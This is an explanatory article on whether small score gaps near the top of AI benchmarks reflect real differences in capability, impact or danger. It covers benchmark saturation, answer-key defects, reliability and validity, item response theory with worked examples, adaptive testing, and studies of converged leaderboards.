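# Do small differences near the top of AI benchmarks predict real-world impact and danger?

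## Benchmarks, ceilings and prediction

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each task, or item, might be an exam question, a photograph to label or a software fault to repair. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by score. On some well-known benchmarks, the leading models now score so close to the maximum that only a few percentage points separate them. It is unclear whether those last points still reflect a difference in ability. Whether any such difference shows up in useful work or in the capacity to do harm is a separate question.

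*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces AI benchmarking to DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA had spent years funding grand promises about translation and machine vision, and it needed to know whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted a scheme in which researchers worked on narrow problems, built their systems with public data, and were graded on held-back examples. A benchmark in this tradition consists of a problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard.

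A benchmark score is usually the share of items the model answers correctly. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the model's short answer must exactly match the answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part. Programming benchmarks often use automatic tests instead of an answer key, and the model's code must pass all the tests for an item to count as correct.

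An invented case will serve for what follows. Model A scores 95% on some benchmark and Model B scores 98%.

### Why scores bunch near the top

A percentage cannot go above 100, so steady improvement must eventually produce smaller and smaller gains in score. Suppose each new generation of models multiplies the odds of a right answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2.5. A model that starts at 50% goes to 71%, then 86%, 94% and 97.5%. The first generation gains 21 points and the fourth gains about 3.5, although the odds improved by the same factor each time.

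Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits S-shaped curves of this kind to real results. The curves are flat near 0%, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%, and on the flat stretches models of widely different general capability get much the same score. (Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' properties together, makes this precise.)

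An item that every leading model answers correctly can't show which is better. When two models score 95% and 98%, the comparison depends entirely on the few items that at least one of them gets wrong. Some of those items are hard, but others are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. ImageNet, the image-labelling benchmark at the centre of the deep learning boom, assigns one label to each picture, but about a fifth of its pictures have several plausible labels, according to an estimate that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite. When researchers regraded the models against all the labels that experts considered acceptable, the gains of one model over another shrank.

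Defects like these can lower a test's ceiling, the highest score it allows in practice, below 100%. If the key is wrong on four items in a hundred, a model that answered every item correctly would score 96%. Model B's 98% would then be suspicious, because B must have given the key's wrong answer on at least two of those items.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and the results no longer separate them reliably. Scores on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits once used to test new methods, have reached about 99.87%, and the field regards the benchmark as essentially solved. Saturation can come quickly because a published score is also a target. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how developers refine the techniques that raise the score and discard the rest. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, the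 leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

### How big is a gap of three points?

B's lead over A is three percentage points. It is also a 60% cut in errors, from five in every hundred items to two, and a rise in the odds of success from 19:1 to 49:1, a factor of about 2.6. These descriptions are all correct, but they are different claims, as applying them to a model that scores 50% shows. Adding three points takes it to 53%, multiplying its odds by 2.6 takes it to 72%, and cutting its errors by 60% takes it to 80%.

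None of them shows how much the gap matters. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that AI capability has no unit that always stands for the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Someone who gets six questions out of ten on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. Converting the scores to odds gives a proper scale for ability to answer the test's questions, but nobody knows how that ability relates to ability at maths.

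*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* attributes part of the problem to how people build tests. When a test has many items of similar difficulty, a modest improvement around that level looks large. If a model solves 60 more of the 300 problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that all 60 require.

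Benchmarks rank models more reliably than they measure the size of the gaps between them. Both essays accept that B's higher score is some evidence that B is better. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their ranking. This result supports the ranking of models spread over years of progress, but it is much weaker evidence for the order of two models three points apart.

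### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have long argued about what test scores mean, and they have separate terms for several concerns that people conflate when they discuss leaderboards.

Reliability concerns whether the same gap would appear again. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines it as the consistency of scores over repeated applications of a measurement procedure. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no definition of a repetition is correct for every purpose, and that the investigator has to choose what may vary. An investigator testing AI models could rerun the same items, since a model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next, or write new items of the same kind, which is a harder test of reliability.

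How much a small lead tells us depends on the number of items in the benchmark. With 100 items, B's lead is three items. In the simplest case, A misses everything B misses and three more items. If the two models were equally good, each of those three items could have gone either way, and all three would favour the same model one time in four, as often as three tossed coins land alike. A three-item lead is therefore weak evidence that B is better. With 1,000 items, the same percentages give B a lead of 30, and chance is no longer a serious explanation. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

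When models score close together, the choice of evaluation sample can determine which one ranks first. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that in more than half of cases, redrawing the evaluation sample changed which model best predicted school grades. Those models all scored poorly, but the same problem arises when scores are close together near the top.

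A gap between two models' scores can be reliable without reflecting a difference in the ability being tested. If B saw three of the hundred answers during training, its lead will come back every time anyone reruns the same items. This is a failure of construct validity, the extent to which a test's items measure what the designer wants to measure, such as "mathematical reasoning". Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes checking construct validity by seeing whether different tests of the same supposed ability share a common signal once the quirks of individual questions are set aside.

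Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts an outcome measured outside the test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the standard procedure, which is to give people the test, later measure the outcome independently for the same people, and compute the correlation between the two, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely they move together. The test need not resemble the outcome. In the paper's example, an employer doesn't care whether an applicant can manipulate blocks, but a score on a blocks test may predict something the employer does care about.

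For AI, the question is about differences between models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) asks whether the differences a benchmark finds correlate with differences in relevant outcomes elsewhere, and whether they add information beyond general measures of capability. Even if both were true across the whole range of scores, they might not hold near the top. A benchmark could show that models scoring 90% are more useful than models scoring 40%, but be no help in choosing between two models near the top.

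### From a score to harm

If model A scores 95% on a benchmark and model B scores 98%, concluding that B is more dangerous combines four inferences.

The best understood step is the one from score to ability on the test, meaning how the model would do on an endless supply of similar items. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this inference is justified if the items are independent of the model, drawn at random from one population, and plentiful. Leaked answers violate independence, and so, to a lesser degree, does tuning new methods against the same test for years.

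Statistics alone can't show that a model will succeed on real tasks. Models can rely on shortcuts; Nguyen cites a study in which image classifiers recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Benchmark tasks also differ from real ones. Under 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) contrasts the narrow tasks of most benchmarks with the messy, open-ended work of real jobs. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that systems with strong scores often fail to be reliably useful in fields such as education and healthcare.

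A gap in task success can then shrink or grow as it turns into economic or scientific impact. Epoch AI's polling found that people who use AI for work mostly use it for only part of a task, so a better model speeds up that part and leaves the rest unchanged. New scientific ideas may also have to wait for physical experiments. But in a winner-take-most market, a company with a slight lead could earn most of the revenue. Lewis gives the example of footballers, the greatest of whom are only a little better than other professionals on measurable qualities such as speed and strength, but may earn many times as much and win many times as many trophies.

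The last step is from capability to harm. Suppose B can find a flaw in a company's software that A would miss. Deliberate harm follows only if somebody who wants to exploit the flaw has access to B, B's safeguards (refusals, monitoring, limits on who may use it) fail to stop them, and the company has not already repaired the flaw, perhaps with B's help. Accidents don't require bad intent, but they happen only if someone has put the model where its mistakes or its own actions can do damage. A may even be more dangerous than B, despite its lower score, if anyone can download A and strip out its safeguards while B is available only through a closely monitored service. Uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with an AI system to what they achieve with the tools they would otherwise use, test only part of this step.

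A chain of positive correlations does not guarantee a positive correlation between its ends, although Lewis suggests that a ranking survives such steps as long as each link has a positive correlation. If scores correlate at 0.5 with success on real tasks, and success on real tasks correlates at 0.5 with economic value, the correlation between scores and value could lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. It is certain to be positive only when the squares of the two correlations add up to more than 1, so two equal correlations must each exceed about 0.71. For the ranking to reverse, some factor would have to link higher scores to lower value. Epoch AI describes one possible factor, "benchmaxxing", in which developers chase high scores while their models lag at the abilities the benchmarks are meant to measure.

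### Noise, or a hidden difference?

One view is that the last few points on a benchmark are noise. The best-documented case comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems on which the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently. They found serious defects in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. A newer model, GPT-5.2, nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems.

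OpenAI concluded that further gains no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work, and stopped reporting the score. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. The audits are a strong reason not to treat small gaps on these two tests as meaningful, though some of the six-point rise may well have come from greater skill.

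The opposing view is that the last few points on a benchmark hide large differences. Lewis suggests that for some jobs, progress may be a "long march through the nines". An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 98% of the time is about as useless as one that does so 95% of the time, and it becomes useful only by clearing the final fraction of a percent. For other jobs, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero might be transformative, and further gains a bonus. On this view, the 60% cut in errors could be the figure that matters, or it could greatly understate the difference between A and B.

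The two views conflict less than they seem to. B's three-point lead might come from a few bad items, and B might still be more capable than A by far more than the test can measure. The lead might also be repeatable but make no difference to anyone's work.

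## What item response theory says about measuring the strongest test-takers

How much B's three-point lead means depends on how precisely the benchmark measures models that strong. We can calculate that precision with item response theory (IRT), which psychometricians developed for human exams, mostly in the 1950s and 1960s. Graduate admissions tests such as the GRE now rely on it. IRT estimates the chance of success on each item separately, whereas a percentage score treats all items alike.

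### The two-parameter model

In the two-parameter model, the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and a test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If a is 1, the chance rises to 73% for a test-taker one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units, 95.3% at three and 98.2% at four. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. If every item on a test has an a of 1 and the same difficulty, A's 95% and B's 98% correspond to abilities 0.95 units apart.

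The scale has no natural zero or unit. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) explains that an analyst can shift and stretch all the abilities and difficulties together, adjust the discriminations to match, and leave every predicted probability unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, often by giving some reference group an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 3 then means three standard deviations above that group's average. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that the estimates depend on which population of test-takers the analyst used. The model does not establish whether the step from 3 to 4 is equal in any deeper sense to the step from 0 to 1.

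An analyst who already has values for a and b can estimate someone's ability by finding the θ that makes the observed answers most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate. Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* gives an example in which an examinee answers three items, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and gets only the second wrong. Baker starts from a guess of θ = 1, at which the model predicts success rates of 88%, 77% and 50%. Those are too high for someone who missed the middle item, so the estimate drops to 0.23. The next round raises it to 0.32, and after that it barely changes. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the examinee could retake the test many times with no memory of it, is 1.23, so three items give only a very rough estimate of ability.

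A test-taker's estimated ability can depend on which items they solve as well as how many. In the two-parameter model, a right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. Briggs, in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, imagines two people who each get one of the same two items right. The person who solves the item with a discrimination of 1 gets an estimated ability of 1.05, while the person who solves the item with a discrimination of 2 gets about 2.1.

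IRT can change the order of two models that took the same test only if the items differ in discrimination, because when all items discriminate equally, ability is just the percentage correct on a different scale. *Position* (2025) warns that two models with identical accuracy may receive different abilities, so that "more capable" means different things on a leaderboard and in an IRT analysis.

### Why precision disappears at the top

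The precision of an ability estimate depends on the test information, which is a sum over all the items:

I(θ) = Σ a²P(1 − P)

SE(θ) = 1 / √I(θ)

The first formula divides the square of the signal by the luck. The signal is the slope of the item's curve, aP(1 − P), which is how much the chance of success changes when ability changes slightly. The luck is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, P(1 − P). The result is a²P(1 − P). Near the top of the curve, the outcome is almost certain, so the variance is small, but the slope shrinks in the same proportion. Because the formula squares the slope but not the variance, the information shrinks too. An item with a discrimination of 1 gives 0.25 units of information about a test-taker with a 50% chance of solving it, 0.09 at 90%, and 0.01 at 99%. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses this property to justify skipping items that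 a model would almost certainly get right or wrong.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, all with a = 1 and b = 0. Four models take it.

| Ability | Expected score | Test information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 39.3 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 9.0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 3.5 | 0.53 |

The two weaker models are one unit apart, and so are the two stronger ones. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For the weaker pair it is 0.21, so the gap is about 4.7 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. For the stronger pair it is 0.63, so the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors. Two equally able models would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, roughly one time in nine. The comparison of the stronger pair is based on about nine or ten errors by one model and three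 or four by the other.

Now replace the items with harder ones, setting b to 3 and leaving everything else alone. The stronger pair should score 50% and 73%, and the gap between them is again 4.7 standard errors. To get the same precision from the easy items, the benchmark would need more than 1,700 of them. The hard version is worse for the weaker pair, who now score 4.7% and 11.9% and stand only 2.5 standard errors apart. (Psychologists who study very able children have long used this remedy, giving them tests written for older students.)

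Something like this happens with real models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) compares scores on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, with scores on one of its own tasks, writing proofs that a computer can check. On MATH 500, DeepSeek 3.1 scores 91.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 91%, but on the proof task DeepSeek scores 49% and Gemini scores 94%. Not all of the wider gap comes from more precise measurement, since writing a valid proof probably draws on somewhat different skills from finding a numerical answer.

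Arkoudas and Batzoglou also distinguish "ceiling saturation", in which the strongest two or three models score around 95% or more, from "discriminative saturation", in which most models score above 90%. They argue that only discriminative saturation makes a benchmark obsolete. That seems right for ranking the whole field, but a benchmark with only ceiling saturation may still be little help in choosing between A and B, because a test can provide plenty of information at ability 0 and almost none at ability 4.

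### Perfect scores

If a model answers all 200 easy items correctly, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of its ability, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely. A model with an ability of 5 would get a perfect score 26% of the time, compared with 83% at an ability of 7 and 99% at 10. Baker describes programs that drop such examinees from the analysis and print a row of asterisks in place of an estimate. Briggs fits a two-parameter model to the results of 1,500 Colorado students on 31 mathematics items, and the software returns infinite abilities for the two students with perfect scores.

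On the 200-item test, a model with an ability below about 4.2 would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. A perfect score therefore supports a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit.

Analysts who need a number have to add an assumption. One approach combines the likelihood with a prior, the distribution of abilities the analyst considers plausible before seeing any answers. The estimate is either the peak of the combined curve (maximum a posteriori, or MAP) or its average (expected a posteriori, or EAP). *Item-Weighted Likelihood Method for Measuring Growth in Longitudinal Study* describes another approach, Thomas Warm's weighted likelihood, which multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the test information. Information goes to zero at extreme abilities, so the product has a peak that can be used as the estimate.

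The choice of prior or method changes the ability estimate a good deal, even though the model's answers are the same. With the usual prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the MAP ability for a perfect score on the 200 easy items is 3.9. Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises it to 5.1. Warm's method gives 6.0. When all the items are identical, this method is equivalent to adding half a right answer and half a wrong one to the record.

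A finite estimate can also be very rough. *Insight orientation scale* reports estimates for a questionnaire scored from 0 to 28. In the middle of the range, going from 14 to 15 points raises the weighted-likelihood estimate by 0.42, and the estimate's standard error is about 0.64. Going from 27 to 28 raises the estimate by 1.31, and its standard error at 28 is 1.60.

Priors also affect models that score close to the maximum. If A gets 190 of the 200 easy items right and B gets 196, maximum likelihood puts them at 2.94 and 3.89. The standard prior lowers these estimates to 2.69 and 3.28, which shrinks the gap from 0.95 to 0.58. It lowers B's estimate more because a prior has the most effect where the test provides the least information. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses EAP for an adaptive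 medical test because it stays stable and finite even when the pattern of answers is extreme. With schoolchildren, the prior can come from thousands of similar earlier students. A new leading AI model has no such stable population behind it, and using a prior based on older models means assuming that it is probably not much better than they were.

### Guesses, slips and wrong answer keys

The two-parameter curve runs from 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, even a model that knows nothing should get about a quarter of the answers right. The three-parameter model therefore adds a floor, c, and the four-parameter model adds an upper limit, d:

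P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

*Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes* describes c as an item's "guessability" and d as a parameter for carelessness. For an AI model, an upper limit below 100% might reflect an ambiguous question or an occasional slip, such as an answer in the wrong format. It can also reflect a wrong answer key, although a wrong key may do more than cap the item's curve. If the keyed answer is a tempting mistake, weak models may be marked correct more often than strong ones.

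Both limits reduce information, because they make it less clear what a right or wrong answer means. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) gives the four-parameter version:

I(θ) = a²(P − c)²(d − P)² / ((d − c)²P(1 − P))

for a single item. In the 200-item example, a guessing floor of 25% narrows the gap between abilities 3 and 4 from 1.6 standard errors to 1.4. An upper limit of 98% with no floor narrows it to 1.1. The upper limit also creates a new kind of perfect score. If every item has a limit of 98%, a model that scores 98% has reached the top of the curve, and its maximum-likelihood ability is infinite. B would be in this position.

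Wrong answer keys do little harm if someone finds them. Suppose four of the 200 items have a wrong key, and AI models of abilities 3 and 4 both miss all four. An analyst who knows which items these are can delete them and lose only 2% of the information. If the analyst doesn't know and fits the two-parameter model to all 200 items, the estimated abilities will on average be about 0.6 units apart, when the true distance is 1. The stronger model's estimated ability falls more because the four false errors more than double its total number of errors.

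Analysts often leave out the upper limit. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added it to the model for four sets of student data. It improved the fit in only two, and the students' estimated abilities generally stayed the same. Presumably most of those students were well below the limit, where setting it slightly under 100% makes little difference.

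The limits are also hard to estimate. Wainer (1981), in *Some Standard Errors in Item Response Theory IRT*, showed that estimating the guessing floor can make the difficulty estimates much less accurate. According to *ASYMPTOTE= item upper and lower asymptotes = No*, from the manual for the IRT program Winsteps, the estimates may be poor where data are sparse, and many analysts fill in a value instead. Estimating an item's upper limit requires test-takers whose ability is far above its difficulty, and there are none for the hardest items on an AI benchmark. If every current model misses an item, the item may be very hard or broken, and we can't tell which from the record of right and wrong answers.

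### Choosing items to suit the model

An item is most informative when its difficulty matches the test-taker's ability, so a tester can save effort by choosing items during the test. Computerised adaptive tests for people do this by estimating the test-taker's ability from the answers so far, picking the unused item that is most informative at that ability, and repeating.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models. They took the published results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), and fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each benchmark. They then tested six other language models whose developers had released checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages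 of training. Each had between 61 and 94 checkpoints, so they could see whether a score rose steadily during training.

They compared the adaptive method with two simpler ones that drew items at random. One reported the percentage correct, and the other converted the answers to an IRT ability estimate. This design separates the benefit of IRT scoring from the benefit of choosing items well.

| Measure | Items | Random, percentage | Random, IRT ability | Adaptive, IRT ability |
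|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting rank on a related benchmark (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation between checkpoints (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Steadiness of the rise during training (1 is perfect) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

With 500 items, IRT scoring alone produced nearly all of the improvement in predicting ranks, and adaptive selection produced all of the drop in fluctuation. This fits the theory, in which the variance of an ability estimate is one over the test information, so a test made of informative items should give steadier results.

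The result most relevant to ceilings comes from OLMo2-7B, a small open model, on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. During the last 30% of training, its percentage score on 500 random items was already high and fluctuated around the same level, while its ability score on 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. If more training did make the model better, the percentage score failed to show progress that better-chosen items from the same benchmark could detect.

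Adaptive selection also picked fewer faulty questions. Hofmann and colleagues counted them using an earlier project that had checked MMLU for wrong labels. A random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 faulty ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Strong models miss faulty questions about as often as weak models do, so these questions tend to have low discrimination. Because the information formula squares discrimination, the method screens out many of them without anyone having to read the questions.

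Testers can also stop once the standard error is small enough. In one demonstration, Hofmann and colleagues stopped when it fell below the average distance between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took around 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. Only the ability estimates from adaptive tests are comparable, because the program gives each model items it has about an even chance of solving. As *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out, the raw pass rate on those items need not be close to the pass rate on the full benchmark.

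It is less clear how far these results apply to the best current models. The six test models were open models with 2.8 billion to 65 billion parameters, and Hofmann and colleagues judged validity by rank on a second benchmark, not by any outcome outside testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzes answers from 192 models and reports that 1% to 3% of the questions in eight safety benchmarks are enough to predict performance on the whole set. But predicting overall scores across a large and varied group is easier than deciding which of the top two models is better.

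Hofmann and colleagues also acknowledge that the fitted scale effectively assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the 102 calibration models solved. A new model stronger than all 102 will quickly reach those items, and the scale doesn't distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones. The team recommends refitting regularly with results from newer models, but refitting can't help if the benchmark has no items left that are hard for the new model.

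### Too few test-takers

The formulas above treat the items' difficulties and discriminations as known, but analysts have to estimate them from answers. The precision of those estimates depends on how many test-takers have abilities near the item's difficulty. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1, and every test-taker's ability is known and equal to the item's difficulty, which is the best possible case. With 1,000 test-takers, the standard error of the estimated difficulty is 0.06. With 100 it is 0.2, and with 12 it is 0.58. If only five models are strong enough to be near the item's level, it is about 0.9, nearly the distance between A and B.

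IRT studies of AI models can have as few as twelve test-takers. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used IRT to examine 11 benchmarks, partly because existing benchmarks separate the top models poorly. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* reuses the data released with that paper, and describes the portion used for fitting as covering 12 models and 29,309 items. The method therefore has to estimate four parameters for each item from at most twelve right-or-wrong answers. If all twelve models solve an item, its difficulty could be any sufficiently low number, just as the ability of a student with a perfect score could be any sufficiently high number.

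In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test four estimation methods. They took realistic item parameters and abilities from six language model benchmarks, generated artificial answers under 18,000 conditions, and checked how well each method recovered the parameters and abilities behind those answers. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could produce unreliable item estimates and rankings when the set of models was small or when abilities were not normally distributed. The abilities of AI models often aren't, since several similar models may cluster near the top with a long tail of weaker ones.

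Errors in the item estimates distort the comparison between A and B less when both models answer the same items. If those items have equal discriminations, the difficulty estimates don't affect which model ranks higher. In an adaptive test, A and B may answer different items, and then errors in the difficulty estimates directly change the estimated gap between them. As a partial remedy, *Laplace-PSN-IRT* proposes selecting items by averaging each item's information over the range of plausible difficulties instead of relying on a single estimate.

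Models are also less independent of one another than people sitting an exam. Many are modified versions of the same base model or learned from overlapping data, and they may share mistakes. As a rough illustration, suppose that 100 models come in ten families of ten, and that answers to an item correlate at 0.5 within each family. By the standard formula for clustered samples, they would provide about as much information about that item as 18 unrelated models. Takayama and Shimizu note that asking one model the same question many times may reduce the noise in its answer but doesn't create another independent test-taker.

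### Getting more from each answer

Takayama and Shimizu's own proposal, from November 2026, tries to extract more information from the test-takers that exist. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question directly, it assigns a probability to each option. One model might put 55% on the right option and another 95%. Ordinary scoring gives both a 1. Their method uses the probability itself as a fractional response, and for models that reveal only their final answers it uses the usual 1 or 0. Both kinds of response go into the same two-parameter model, and the fitting procedure chooses abilities and item parameters that minimise the sum of

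−[q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)]

over all the answers, where q is the response, whether fractional or not, and P is the model's prediction.

Takayama and Shimizu simulated 100 models that gave only right-or-wrong answers to 100 items. Adding 50 models that reported probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 right-or-wrong models. When the initial models reported probabilities, adding right-or-wrong models at first made the item estimates worse, because the noisier answers received equal weight. The size of these effects depends on how noisy the simulated probabilities were, which the researchers chose themselves rather than deriving from real systems.

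They then applied the method to MMLU, combining probabilities for thousands of models from one public leaderboard with right-or-wrong answers from another. The combined data covered 6,544 model entries, but these were less varied than that many independent models would be. When the researchers plotted estimated ability against average probability for questions about government and politics, models derived from the Mistral family formed a visibly separate band.

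For 22 models in both sources, right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did. Much of the difference comes from how the two leaderboards record answers. A model that puts 60% on the correct option for every question has an average probability of 0.6, but it scores 100% if it always picks its most probable option. The method assumes that both kinds of response have the same average at a given ability, which was not true here.

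The MMLU results also show how much item estimates can depend on who took the test. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero, compared with five of 193 in government and politics. Such questions contribute nothing to an ability estimate. The mathematics questions were among the hardest for these models, so the zero estimates may be due to most of the models being close to guessing. If so, some of the same questions might discriminate well among stronger models. A single ability may also describe the mathematics answers poorly, since the largest common factor accounted for only 21% of their variation, compared with 64% in high school psychology.

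Fractional responses have two further drawbacks for the strongest models. First, some developers don't release the probabilities, and models that reason at length before answering have no direct equivalent, because the probability of the final answer depends on the preceding reasoning. Second, extra respondents in the simulations improved the item estimates much more than the ability estimates for models already in the sample, whose answers had not changed. If nearly every item is easy for both A and B, better estimates of how easy those items are will barely reduce the uncertainty about which model is stronger.

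## Studies of benchmarks whose scores have converged

Published leaderboards give some idea of how often real benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models, the oldest more than nine years old. They selected benchmarks used in at least five of 61 model reports from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers then recorded each benchmark's top scores, age, size and design.

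### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are approaching the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are too close to separate but aren't approaching that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may separate the top models again when a new kind of model scores well above the rest, whereas a saturated one has little left to measure. Slides about the paper (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, as an example of stagnation.

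To put a number on this, the team built a saturation index. It compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and m is the effective number of items. The index is 1 when the five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues class saturation as high at 0.7 or more and very high at 0.9 or more. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

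The index covers only the first of the two conditions. The team uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though the leading models score only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated. So the study's count of saturated benchmarks, nearly half of those it examined, includes some on which the models' scores are merely close together.

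### How much the verdict depends on one setting

The effective number of items, m, is the square root of the number of items in the benchmark. A benchmark with 10,000 items counts as having 100, and one with 500 counts as having about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want size to dominate the results.

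The choice of effective sample size can greatly change the index. Suppose the first and fifth models score 95% and 93% on 10,000 items. With an effective sample of 100, the standard error of the gap is 3.4 percentage points, so the gap is 0.6 standard errors and the index is about 0.70, just enough for "high saturation". If all 10,000 items count, the standard error is 0.34 points, the gap is about six standard errors, and the index is almost zero. The first model got 200 more items right than the fifth, and luck in the choice of items can't plausibly explain a lead that large.

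Akhtar and colleagues publish the figures needed to do the same recalculation for five real benchmarks. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam of very hard academic questions.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index at the default | Index if every item counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
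| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Counting every item doesn't fix the index. On MATH-500, the first model got 496 items right and the fifth got 491. Few statisticians would trust this gap of 1.4 standard errors, yet the index drops to 0.14, or "low saturation". The top and bottom scores in any group of five models will differ somewhat by chance. If the five models were equally able and their errors were independent, the gap between first and fifth would average about 1.6 standard errors. The index would then reach 0.7 only about one time in forty, so the benchmark would rarely count as saturated.

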